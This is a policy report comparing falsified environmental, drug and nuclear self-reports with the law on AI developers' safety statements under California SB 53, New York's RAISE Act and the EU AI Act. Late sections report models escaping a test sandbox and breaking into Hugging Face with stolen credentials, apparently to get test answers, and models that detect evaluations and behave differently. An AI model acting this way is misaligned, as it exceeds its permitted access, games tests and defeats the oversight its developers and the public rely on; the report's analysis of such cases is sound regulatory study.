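The auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low across all the air and water pollutants. About 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The repeat tests found 44% of readings over the limit, so the auditors had hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations.

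Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the average understatement shrank by 70%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came mostly from the rules and not from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mainly because they discharged less into water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

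The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often stayed above the limit. These plants cut the most because the regulator reserved serious penalties mainly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed what a plant did mainly if they exposed it to a serious penalty.

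The experiment added no criminal penalty. In terms of the economic models, the repeat tests raised the chance of catching a lie, and the fixed fee removed much of the auditor's reward for telling one. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

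Gujarat's auditors were paid by the businesses they tested, as were the American laboratory owners who went to prison for inventing wastewater results. But the main risk for a Gujarat auditor was losing certification rather than prison, so the 29% figure is not an estimate for the United States.

### Gaps just above a limit

Repeat tests are expensive, and nobody can repeat last year's readings. A cheaper method is to check only the reported figures for too many results just below a limit and too few just above it.

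Suppose a regulator collects monthly ammonia reports from many similar plants, all with a limit of 10 milligrams per litre. The table shows how many reports might fall in each band near the limit under three sets of conditions.

| Reported average (mg/l) | Normal operation | Plants work harder to stay below 10 | Operators falsify 24 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.5 | 44 | 54 | 44 |
| 9.5–10.0 | 40 | 48 | 64 |
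| 10.0–10.5 | 36 | 32 | 12 |
| 10.5–11.0 | 32 | 18 | 32 |

Plants that work harder to comply file more reports below the limit, but the counts still fall gradually from one band to the next, because operators can't control ammonia exactly. In the falsified reports, operators have moved 24 of the 36 results just above the limit into the band below, so the count drops from 64 to 12 and then rises to 32. If the reports were honest, a split this lopsided between the two middle bands would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

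In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) applied a formal version of this test to ten years of air data from 113 Chinese cities. The central government judged city officials partly by how many "blue-sky days" their city had, which were days when an air pollution index stayed below 100. A city with automatic monitors could get full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified. Ghanem and Zhang estimated how common readings were just below and just above the cut-off, then tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain.

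Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious break in 61 cities (55%) for PM10, the small airborne particles that most often prevented a blue-sky day. At their significance level, they would expect about five or six such cities by chance. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted, so officials had little to gain by changing those figures. In a separate comparison of similar cities, manipulation appeared most likely on clear days with little wind, when a false low reading is hardest to notice.

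Some cities closed factories temporarily to reach their targets. That would push readings below the cut-off, but it shouldn't create a sharp break, because no city can control its air that precisely. The test also misses some lies, such as subtracting the same amount from every reading, which lowers them all without creating a break. So the 55% could be too low as well as too high.

### Patterns in first digits

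Another test relies on Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers in many large data sets. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. For example, a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1, because it has to double to get from 1 to 2 but grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10.

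People who make up figures don't usually reproduce this pattern. *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* points out that most people don't know it, and that people who make up numbers also tend to avoid repeated digits and endings such as 0 and 5. Accountants check digits for these signs of fraud, and researchers have tried similar tests on pollution reports.

In *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment of Self-Reported Wastewater Treatment Plant*, Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017) tested three years of self-reported discharges from sewage works in one US state. They concluded that Benford's law alone may not be reliable for judging one pollutant at one plant, but could help regulators decide which kinds of plant and pollutant to check first. The law works best when values vary widely, but a well-run plant whose ammonia always stays between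 6 and 9 milligrams per litre will never report a figure that begins with 1. Beiglou and colleagues also note that regulatory agencies themselves have suggested that state and federal enforcement is unlikely to detect fraud in self-reports.

The digit test is more convincing when it is combined with independent readings. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared readings from EPA's own air monitors with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American plants report their chemical emissions. Plants had reported large reductions that the monitors did not always confirm. This is weaker evidence of lying than the Gujarat results, because plants may estimate their releases and can make honest mistakes. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) also used Benford's law in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*,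 and their results suggest that reporting improved for at least one pollutant, lead.

*Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* shows that Beijing's official data fitted Benford's law poorly until the city changed its measurements at the end of 2012, and closely from then on. Data from the US Embassy's air monitor there fitted the law equally well throughout, so the change was probably in the reporting rather than the air.

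### Power-plant monitors and satellites

In July 2014 China cut its limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power stations from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. Automatic monitors in the chimneys sent hourly readings to a public website. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared those readings with NASA satellite measurements of the air around each plant, which plant managers could not alter. It used 35 plants with at least half the coal capacity, or other generating capacity, within 35 kilometres, so that neighbouring power stations would distort the satellite data less.

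Where the limit was 200, the two sources roughly agreed. The chimney monitors recorded a fall of about 28% and the satellite a fall of about 19%. Where the limit was 50, the monitors recorded a fall of about 40%, but the satellite showed no change. (Karplus and colleagues report these changes in log points, a logarithmic scale on which the monitors' two falls are 32.5 and 51.) If the satellite readings had followed the monitors as closely as they did where the limit was 200, the readings would have fallen by more than a quarter.

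Plants in the strict regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, a pattern that Karplus and colleagues did not find elsewhere. Managers had a motive to falsify data, since the penalties for it had historically been lower than those for breaking the emissions standard. But the sample from the strict regions was small, and the plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors, which would explain the mismatch without any false readings. Falsification was also not universal, because the monitors there showed compliance falling from nearly 100% to about half once the new limit applied, so many plants were openly reporting violations.

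Automatic monitoring can expose earlier false reports. Greenstone, He and colleagues studied 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities as the country automated its air monitoring, according to the American Economic Association. Reported pollution rose when the new equipment started, although satellite measurements showed no change in the air. Online searches for face masks tripled, which suggests the earlier figures had led people to take fewer precautions.

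People can still tamper with the sensor when monitoring is automated, as the officials in Xi'an did with cotton yarn. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes a new cottage industry of consultants who specialise in falsifying emissions data.

### Why an anomaly is not proof against a person

In the ammonia example, 64 reports fall just below the limit and 24 of them are false. A report picked at random from that band has a 37.5% chance of being false, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The gap is strong evidence that someone in the group lied, but it doesn't identify the false reports.

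Even with the right report, a prosecutor would still have to prove who changed the figure and that they knew it was wrong. A Chinese city's daily figure was an average over 24 hours and several stations, so many people could have influenced it. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that a city could discard its worst hours by blaming faulty equipment, though some of the faults would have been real.

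A sharp break at a single plant can also have an innocent cause. If the plant holds its wastewater in a tank and tests it before release, it can re-treat any batch over the limit of 10, and its honest reports will stop abruptly at that value. An anomaly is therefore more useful as a reason to inspect than as proof of falsification. Investigators can compare the suspicious reports with laboratory notebooks, instrument logs and the recollections of the people who took the samples, and a case against a named person would rest on that evidence.

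### Clinical trials that failed FDA inspections

The FDA's inspections of drug trials provide some evidence of falsification from outside the criminal courts. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) drew on documents about 421 trial-site inspections that received the agency's worst rating between 1998 and 2013. Most of the documents came from warning letters and from proceedings to disqualify or ban researchers. They mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife and a group of students could identify only about 100. Seife wrote in Slate (2015) that the redactions hid the drug makers in the other 500 or so.

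Seife could match 57 published trials to specific violations. In 22 of them (39%), the FDA had cited researchers for falsification or submitting false information. The 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned the problems that inspectors had found. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so lack of time rarely explains the omission. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

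Some of the omissions mattered. In a large trial of the blood thinner apixaban, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the drug's reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant, but the published articles did not discuss this. In other cases the researchers may have left out the bad data without telling readers, which would have protected the results.

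Seife describes one prosecution, of a researcher who falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function. The patient died after the first dose of chemotherapy. The researcher pleaded guilty to fraud and criminally negligent homicide and received 71 months in prison. Unlike the fraud in the Florida cases, which involved invented patients, this falsification endangered a real person.

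The 39% covers only trials that had already failed an inspection, so it is not the rate of falsification in drug trials generally. Of all 644 inspections of trial sites in fiscal year 2013, about 2% received the worst rating, which also covers violations that involve no lying. The true rate of falsification could still be higher than 2%, because inspectors compare the trial's forms with patients' charts, and a clinic that invents both consistently may pass.

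### How prosecuted cases came to light

The prosecutions for false drug, nuclear and environmental records began in several ways. These cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show which way is most common.

Employees and contractors have exposed some of the largest frauds, including those at Ranbaxy and TEPCO. Insiders can say who gave the order and which tests never happened, which can't be learned from statistics. US law sometimes allows them to be paid for this evidence. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court can give up to half of the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. A ship's engineer could receive up to $750,000 from a $1.5 million fine.

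Workers who raise safety concerns also risk retaliation. They may find it hard to prove, since NRC investigators rarely substantiated retaliation complaints.

Customers who pay for false data can discover the lie, which is how the Tellus case allegedly began. A drug company can spot odd results at one clinic more easily by comparing it with many others in the same trial. A sewage works has no customer with a similar reason to check its reports.

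Inspectors find other cases by making their own measurements or comparing records with equipment. EPA's tests exposed Hino's false engine data, and Coast Guard officers check oil record books when ships reach port. Sometimes physical damage shows that a report was false, as when workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the reactor lid.

These routes probably miss some lies more than others. A fraud that needs several people's help can end when one of them talks, but a technician who invents a reading alone has no accomplice to report it. Prosecuted cases therefore probably overrepresent large, long-running frauds.

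### The ratio of prosecuted to actual falsification

None of these field studies checked whether anyone was charged over the false data, so they can't show what share of falsification led to charges. The NRC's figures come closest. Its investigators substantiated 50 cases of false or incomplete information in five years, while its published accounts since 2013 describe four cases that ended in convictions for falsification. If those accounts are complete, fewer than one in ten of the substantiated cases led to a conviction. The share of all falsification that ends in conviction must be lower still, because investigators never hear about some of it.

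Nobody has measured how often US plants falsify their water discharge reports, and any estimate of the share prosecuted depends almost entirely on that rate. Uhlmann counted 51 water defendants charged with false statements or obstruction over six years, or between eight and nine a year. Suppose 10,000 plants file discharge reports. If one in a hundred falsifies a report each year, prosecutors charge people at fewer than a tenth of those 100 plants. If only one in a thousand does, prosecutors could be catching most of the ten. The field studies make the lower rate hard to believe, but they don't establish the higher one.

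The Gujarat results also bear on whether lying makes prosecution more likely. Auditors there hid about 65% of the readings that broke the limit. In Uhlmann's study, 63% of prosecuted pollution defendants had deceived someone. If American violators lied as often as Gujarat's auditors, liars would be no more common among prosecuted defendants than among violators in general, with no sign that prosecutors single them out. American permit holders probably lie less often, since they risk prison, but only repeat tests at a random sample of US plants could show how much less.

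## The law on AI developers' safety statements

American law does not yet treat AI companies' safety reports like discharge monitoring reports. California requires the largest developers to publish results from their own risk assessments and can sue a company that misstates them, but its statute creates no crime. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union can impose much larger fines than either state. A US prosecutor would have to use a general offence to charge someone over a false AI safety report, and none appears to have done so.

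### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

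The main duties, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are these:

- A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.
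- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

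Unlike a water permit, SB 53 lets developers choose their own AI evaluations, the tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and set their own thresholds for concern. They then publish a summary, which can omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while empowering government to verify what they say. Verification is limited so far, because SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services run its own tests or demand raw results, as EPA can with wastewater.

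### What a false statement costs in California

SB 53 bans a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also can't make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

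This rule is broader than the Clean Water Act's reporting offence in two ways. It covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so the argument that succeeded in *Thompson* would not help a developer that told a half-truth. It also covers some honest mistakes, because it exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a careless claim could still be liable, whereas a plant operator is liable only for reporting a figure they know is false.

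The penalty is much weaker. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so the ban applies to them without a matching fine. No officer has to sign a certification, and the company pays the fine. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

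The economic model of self-reporting suggests that fines of up to $1 million per violation are too small to make honesty cheaper than lying. Suppose a large developer has failed to follow its framework, which is itself a violation. Admitting the failure could cost it $1 million. If it falsely claims to have complied and the state finds out, it faces two violations and up to $2 million. With maximum fines and a 5% risk of detection, lying costs $100,000 on average, and honesty would be cheaper only if the state caught more than half of such lies. Admitting the failure might also delay a release, which could cost far more than either fine.

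The calculation uses maximum penalties. The Attorney General could ask for much less from a company that confessed, or for more by counting several false statements as separate violations. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine. Still, a company with over $500 million in revenue can easily afford $1 million, so the fine alone is unlikely to decide whether it tells the truth.

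### Whistleblower protection

Insiders exposed some of the largest frauds in the environmental, drug and nuclear cases. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that it has broken the Act, including by making false statements, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

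If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. This demanding standard could ease the difficulty NRC investigators had in substantiating retaliation.

Critics object that SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude too many people. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the legislative analysis confirms that they removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who notices an altered test result isn't covered either, though California's general whistleblower law may still apply. Unlike the ship-pollution Act, SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward.

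### The Hugging Face hack

The first major test of SB 53 showed how narrow its reporting duty is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, using stolen credentials and other methods, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state agreed.

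Most kinds of critical safety incident in the Act involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no one has reported any from the hack. Another kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

SB 53 therefore probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack, but a misleading public account of it might have broken the law. A developer in that position has a legal reason to stay silent.

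State officials have investigated the hack anyway. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). These investigations concern the hack and OpenAI's safeguards. California does not appear to have collected a penalty from anyone under SB 53's ban on false statements.

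California has since passed laws, signed in September, that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The Gujarat experiment suggests that how well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their tests.

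### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The new text, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's ban on false or misleading statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

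New York's law is stronger than California's in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this office has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts, and face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the whistleblower protection and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts.

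New York's RAISE Act has not been enforced yet because it is not in force. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

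The EU AI Act ties its fines to company size. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 99 separately allows fines for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products.

| Law | In force | False information covered | Fault | Maximum penalty |
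|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's framework | No violation if the statement was in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | August 2, 2026, for fines | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Intentional or negligent | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
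| EU AI Act, Article 99 | August 2, 2025 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities or certifying bodies | Affects the size of the fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €600 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the average fine for lying would be €30 million, hundreds of times the figure for California. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, which should make a lie easier to detect. It does not appear to have fined an AI developer for misleading it, but it has had that power for only four months.

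The American state laws may not last. DWT warns that both laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation, including an executive order in which President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

Early drafts of California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made false safety certifications a crime. The drafts required the developer of a very large model to certify each year that it had complied with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed an exemption because its model could not have hazardous capabilities also had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries two to four years in prison in California.

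Like the water permit system, this involved a named officer, a signature and a possible prison sentence. The investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several large AI companies. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Opponents also argued that nobody could reliably predict what a general-purpose model might do when other people used it, so an executive's signed statement would be a guess. They thought large companies could hire lawyers to manage the legal risk, but start-ups and developers of open models might leave the state or give up.

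Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model would not be a crime. Supporters could also point out that people routinely sign documents such as tax returns under penalty of perjury. The state would depend on the developer's own account of its tests, which is the usual reason for punishing false reports.

Wiener was right on the main point, since failing to foresee misuse is not perjury. But the critics' worry had some basis in California law. Under section 125 of the state's Penal Code, a person who states without qualification something they don't know to be true is treated as if they knew it was false. An honest belief, even a mistaken one, is still a defence, but an executive who certified a model without qualification despite real doubts would have been at some risk.

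Better wording could have removed most of that risk. A certification limited to the signer's knowledge and belief, like the one on a discharge monitoring report, could have covered which tests the company ran and what results it got, and left out predictions about safety. (Whether an evaluation result can be false in the way an ammonia figure can is a separate difficulty.)

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to the bill that removed the perjury provisions and left only civil penalties. Both houses passed it later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the veto message quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models. The perjury provisions can't have been the reason for the veto, because they had already been removed.

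SB 53 followed a year later without the clause. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 and similar bills in other states as partly a response to the dispute over SB 1047. It says they focus on transparency instead of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

### General crimes that already apply

Lying to the government about an AI model can be illegal even though there is no specific offence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. If a developer knowingly gave it a false evaluation result, section 1001 could apply even if no law required the company to share the result. The result could be material to the centre's decision about which capabilities to test next, for example.

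A developer might commit a crime by altering a dangerous result. Leaving the result out would be harder to prosecute as concealment, because a voluntary agreement may not create the necessary duty to disclose.

Section 1001 probably doesn't cover false reports to California or New York, because no federal agency oversees SB 53 or the RAISE Act the way EPA oversees state water programmes.

State criminal law could partly fill that gap. New York already makes it a crime to file a written statement with a public office knowing that it contains false information. If the filer intends to defraud the state, the offence is a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. From January 2027, these provisions could apply to a false incident report or risk summary sent to the Department of Financial Services. California has a comparable offence for filing false documents with a public office, but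 applying it to an AI risk summary would be untested. These offences are less likely to cover the published transparency reports, because a claim that a company only posts on its own website is not a filing.

Federal fraud law applies if a company lies to investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was preparing its first public share offering. A company making such an offering must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and anyone who wilfully includes an untrue statement of material fact in it can go to prison for up to five years. Securities law also punishes omissions that make a statement misleading. If a developer hid a test result serious enough to delay its main product, a prosecutor could argue that the result mattered to investors.

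### Prosecutions over false claims about AI

Prosecutors have charged several founders with lying about AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app used AI to complete online purchases without human help, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. No conviction appears to have been reported by the end of 2025.

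Paul Roberts ran Kubient, a company that sold a tool that supposedly used AI to detect fraudulent online advertising. He had Kubient book $1.3 million in revenue for scans the tool had not carried out, and fabricated reports made it look as if the scans had taken place. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024 and was sentenced in March 2025 to a year and a day in prison. The fabricated reports resemble the invented laboratory results in the water cases, but the victims were Kubient's investors.

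In 2024 prosecutors also charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company that claimed to use AI to find job candidates for its clients. She allegedly lied largely about customers and revenue, and AI was part of the sales pitch.

Like the Florida clinic cases, these cases rest on ordinary fraud charges, and they concern investors' money rather than safety tests. Saniger allegedly claimed an ability that his software didn't have. A safety regulator would worry about the opposite lie, because a frontier developer that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards would have a reason to claim that its model lacked a dangerous ability. The prosecutions show that courts can handle a dispute over what an AI product did, at least when the truth is as simple as people doing the work by hand, but they are weak evidence that prosecutors would take on a false safety evaluation.

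### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had begun investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law that summer and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

The FTC can act against deceptive claims without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its powers are civil, and a first deceptive claim usually leads to an order to stop instead of a fine. But anyone who knowingly gives the agency a false answer during an inquiry can face criminal charges under section 1001, and false testimony under oath can be perjury. The FTC Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to wilfully make a false statement in a report that the Act requires. If the agency demands such a report,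 a false account of a safety test in it could be a federal crime, even though Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

### Proposed crimes

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason, whose headline warns that the bill would "criminalize" today's AI, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its central crime is forbidden development, not false reporting. But section 1001 would cover lies to the new department even if the bill didn't mention them, because the department would be a federal agency. If it relied on developers to report whether their models had the banned traits, prosecutors might well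 charge developers with false reporting instead, as they do with foreign ships.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would also punish conduct rather than lies. It would ban Americans from helping to develop AI in China and from importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

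By contrast, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Energy Department information about advanced models and take part in its testing programme. Its stated penalty is civil, at least $1 million a day. It would still extend criminal law indirectly, because section 1001 would apply to the safety information developers gave to a federal agency. All three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

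In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend the reporting duty to incidents like the Hugging Face hack and require reports within 24 hours. It would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. The summary mentions emergency orders and stronger whistleblower protection but no criminal penalties. Evaluators with good access to test records could make false reports much easier to catch, as the repeat tests did in Gujarat.

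## When an AI evaluation report would be provably false

To punish a false safety report under any of these laws, a government must first show that something in it was false, or at least misleading. With an ammonia reading, that can be as simple as comparing the reported number with the laboratory's. An AI evaluation also produces numbers, but the developer usually decides how to obtain them and what they mean.

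### How an ammonia reading differs from an evaluation score

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out its full ability. Wastewater testing has no close equivalent, because a chemist doesn't find more ammonia in a sample by trying harder.

| | Ammonia in wastewater | Ability of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
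| Method | The permit states where, how often and how to sample | The developer chooses the tasks and the elicitation |
| Unit | Milligrams per litre | Often the share of tasks solved, which depends on the tasks |
| Limit | A number that the regulator writes into the permit | Often a threshold that the developer writes and can change |
| Evidence left afterwards | Laboratory records, and a sample that lasts a few weeks | Test logs and the model itself, if the developer keeps them |
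| Who can repeat the test | The regulator can take its own sample | Before release, only people the developer lets use the model |

AI tests are easier to check in one respect than past wastewater discharges, which nobody can go back and sample. A developer can store the exact model and run the same tasks again years later. An investigator with the model, the prompts and the tool settings could come close to reproducing the original test.

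The limit is a bigger problem because developers can change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of the company's own thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to move a threshold they set themselves when crossing it seems harmless (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A developer that changes a threshold openly is not lying, but when it reports that a model is "below our threshold", readers need to know which version of the threshold it means.

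A genuine score can also misrepresent how a model behaves in use. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, discusses the problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's confidence in the model under review rested partly on several weeks of public use. Anthropic's August report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, because the behaviour may be more common than the company believes.

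Volkswagen's diesel engines also ran differently on the test rollers than on the road, but its engineers had written the software to make them do so. An AI developer may not know that its model recognises the test. In that case, the reported score would be true, and claiming that it represents ordinary use would be an honest mistake. The claim would be a knowing falsehood only if the developer made it after seeing evidence that the model behaved differently under test.

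### Five tests and four reported results

Suppose a developer's published framework says it will add safeguards before releasing any model that can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Staff test a new model in five set-ups. It solves 22 tasks with a plain prompt, 31 with software tools, 38 with tools and more time, and 46 with several attempts at each task. In the fifth, staff first train the model on similar tasks, and it solves 61. The developer releases the model without the safeguards and reports only the first four scores.

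The release is the underlying breach, because the developer has not followed its framework. Whether there is also a false statement depends on the wording around the four scores:

- "The model's highest score was 46" is false.
- "No test crossed our threshold" is false.
- "We tested the model in four set-ups" is literally true, since four of the five are among those it tried, but most readers would take it to mean only four.
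- A bare list of the four scores contains no false statement, but it misleads anyone who assumes that the list is complete.

After *Thompson*, a prosecutor would have trouble basing a charge on the bare list under any offence that covers only false statements. If the developer had sent the list to a federal agency, the prosecutor could try the concealment clause of section 1001, but would need to show that the developer had a legal duty to disclose the fifth score. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so the list would probably violate it, and the developer could face a civil penalty.

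A sewage works that left one of five ammonia samples out of its monthly average would have filed a false figure, because EPA's rules specify which results the average must include. No equivalent rule specifies which results an AI developer's report must include, which is the main reason the same omission there would be only misleading.

The table compares the omission with three other cases. It assumes that the statements are material and that the staff who wrote them knew what tests the company had run.

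| What the developer did | Status | Offence limited to knowing false statements | SB 53's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a score of 46 for a set-up that nobody ran | False | Yes | Yes |
| Left out the fifth score and gave 46 as the highest | False | Yes | Yes |
| Left out the fifth score and listed the other four | Misleading | Probably not | Probably |
| Ran only the plain-prompt test and described it accurately | Neither | No | No |
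| Ran all five, reported all five, and argued that the fifth shouldn't count | Neither | No | No |

An invented score would be the easiest to prove false, and it closely resembles the invented wastewater results that sent laboratory owners to prison. Every test run leaves logs and uses computing time, so the absence of both would be strong evidence that the run never took place.

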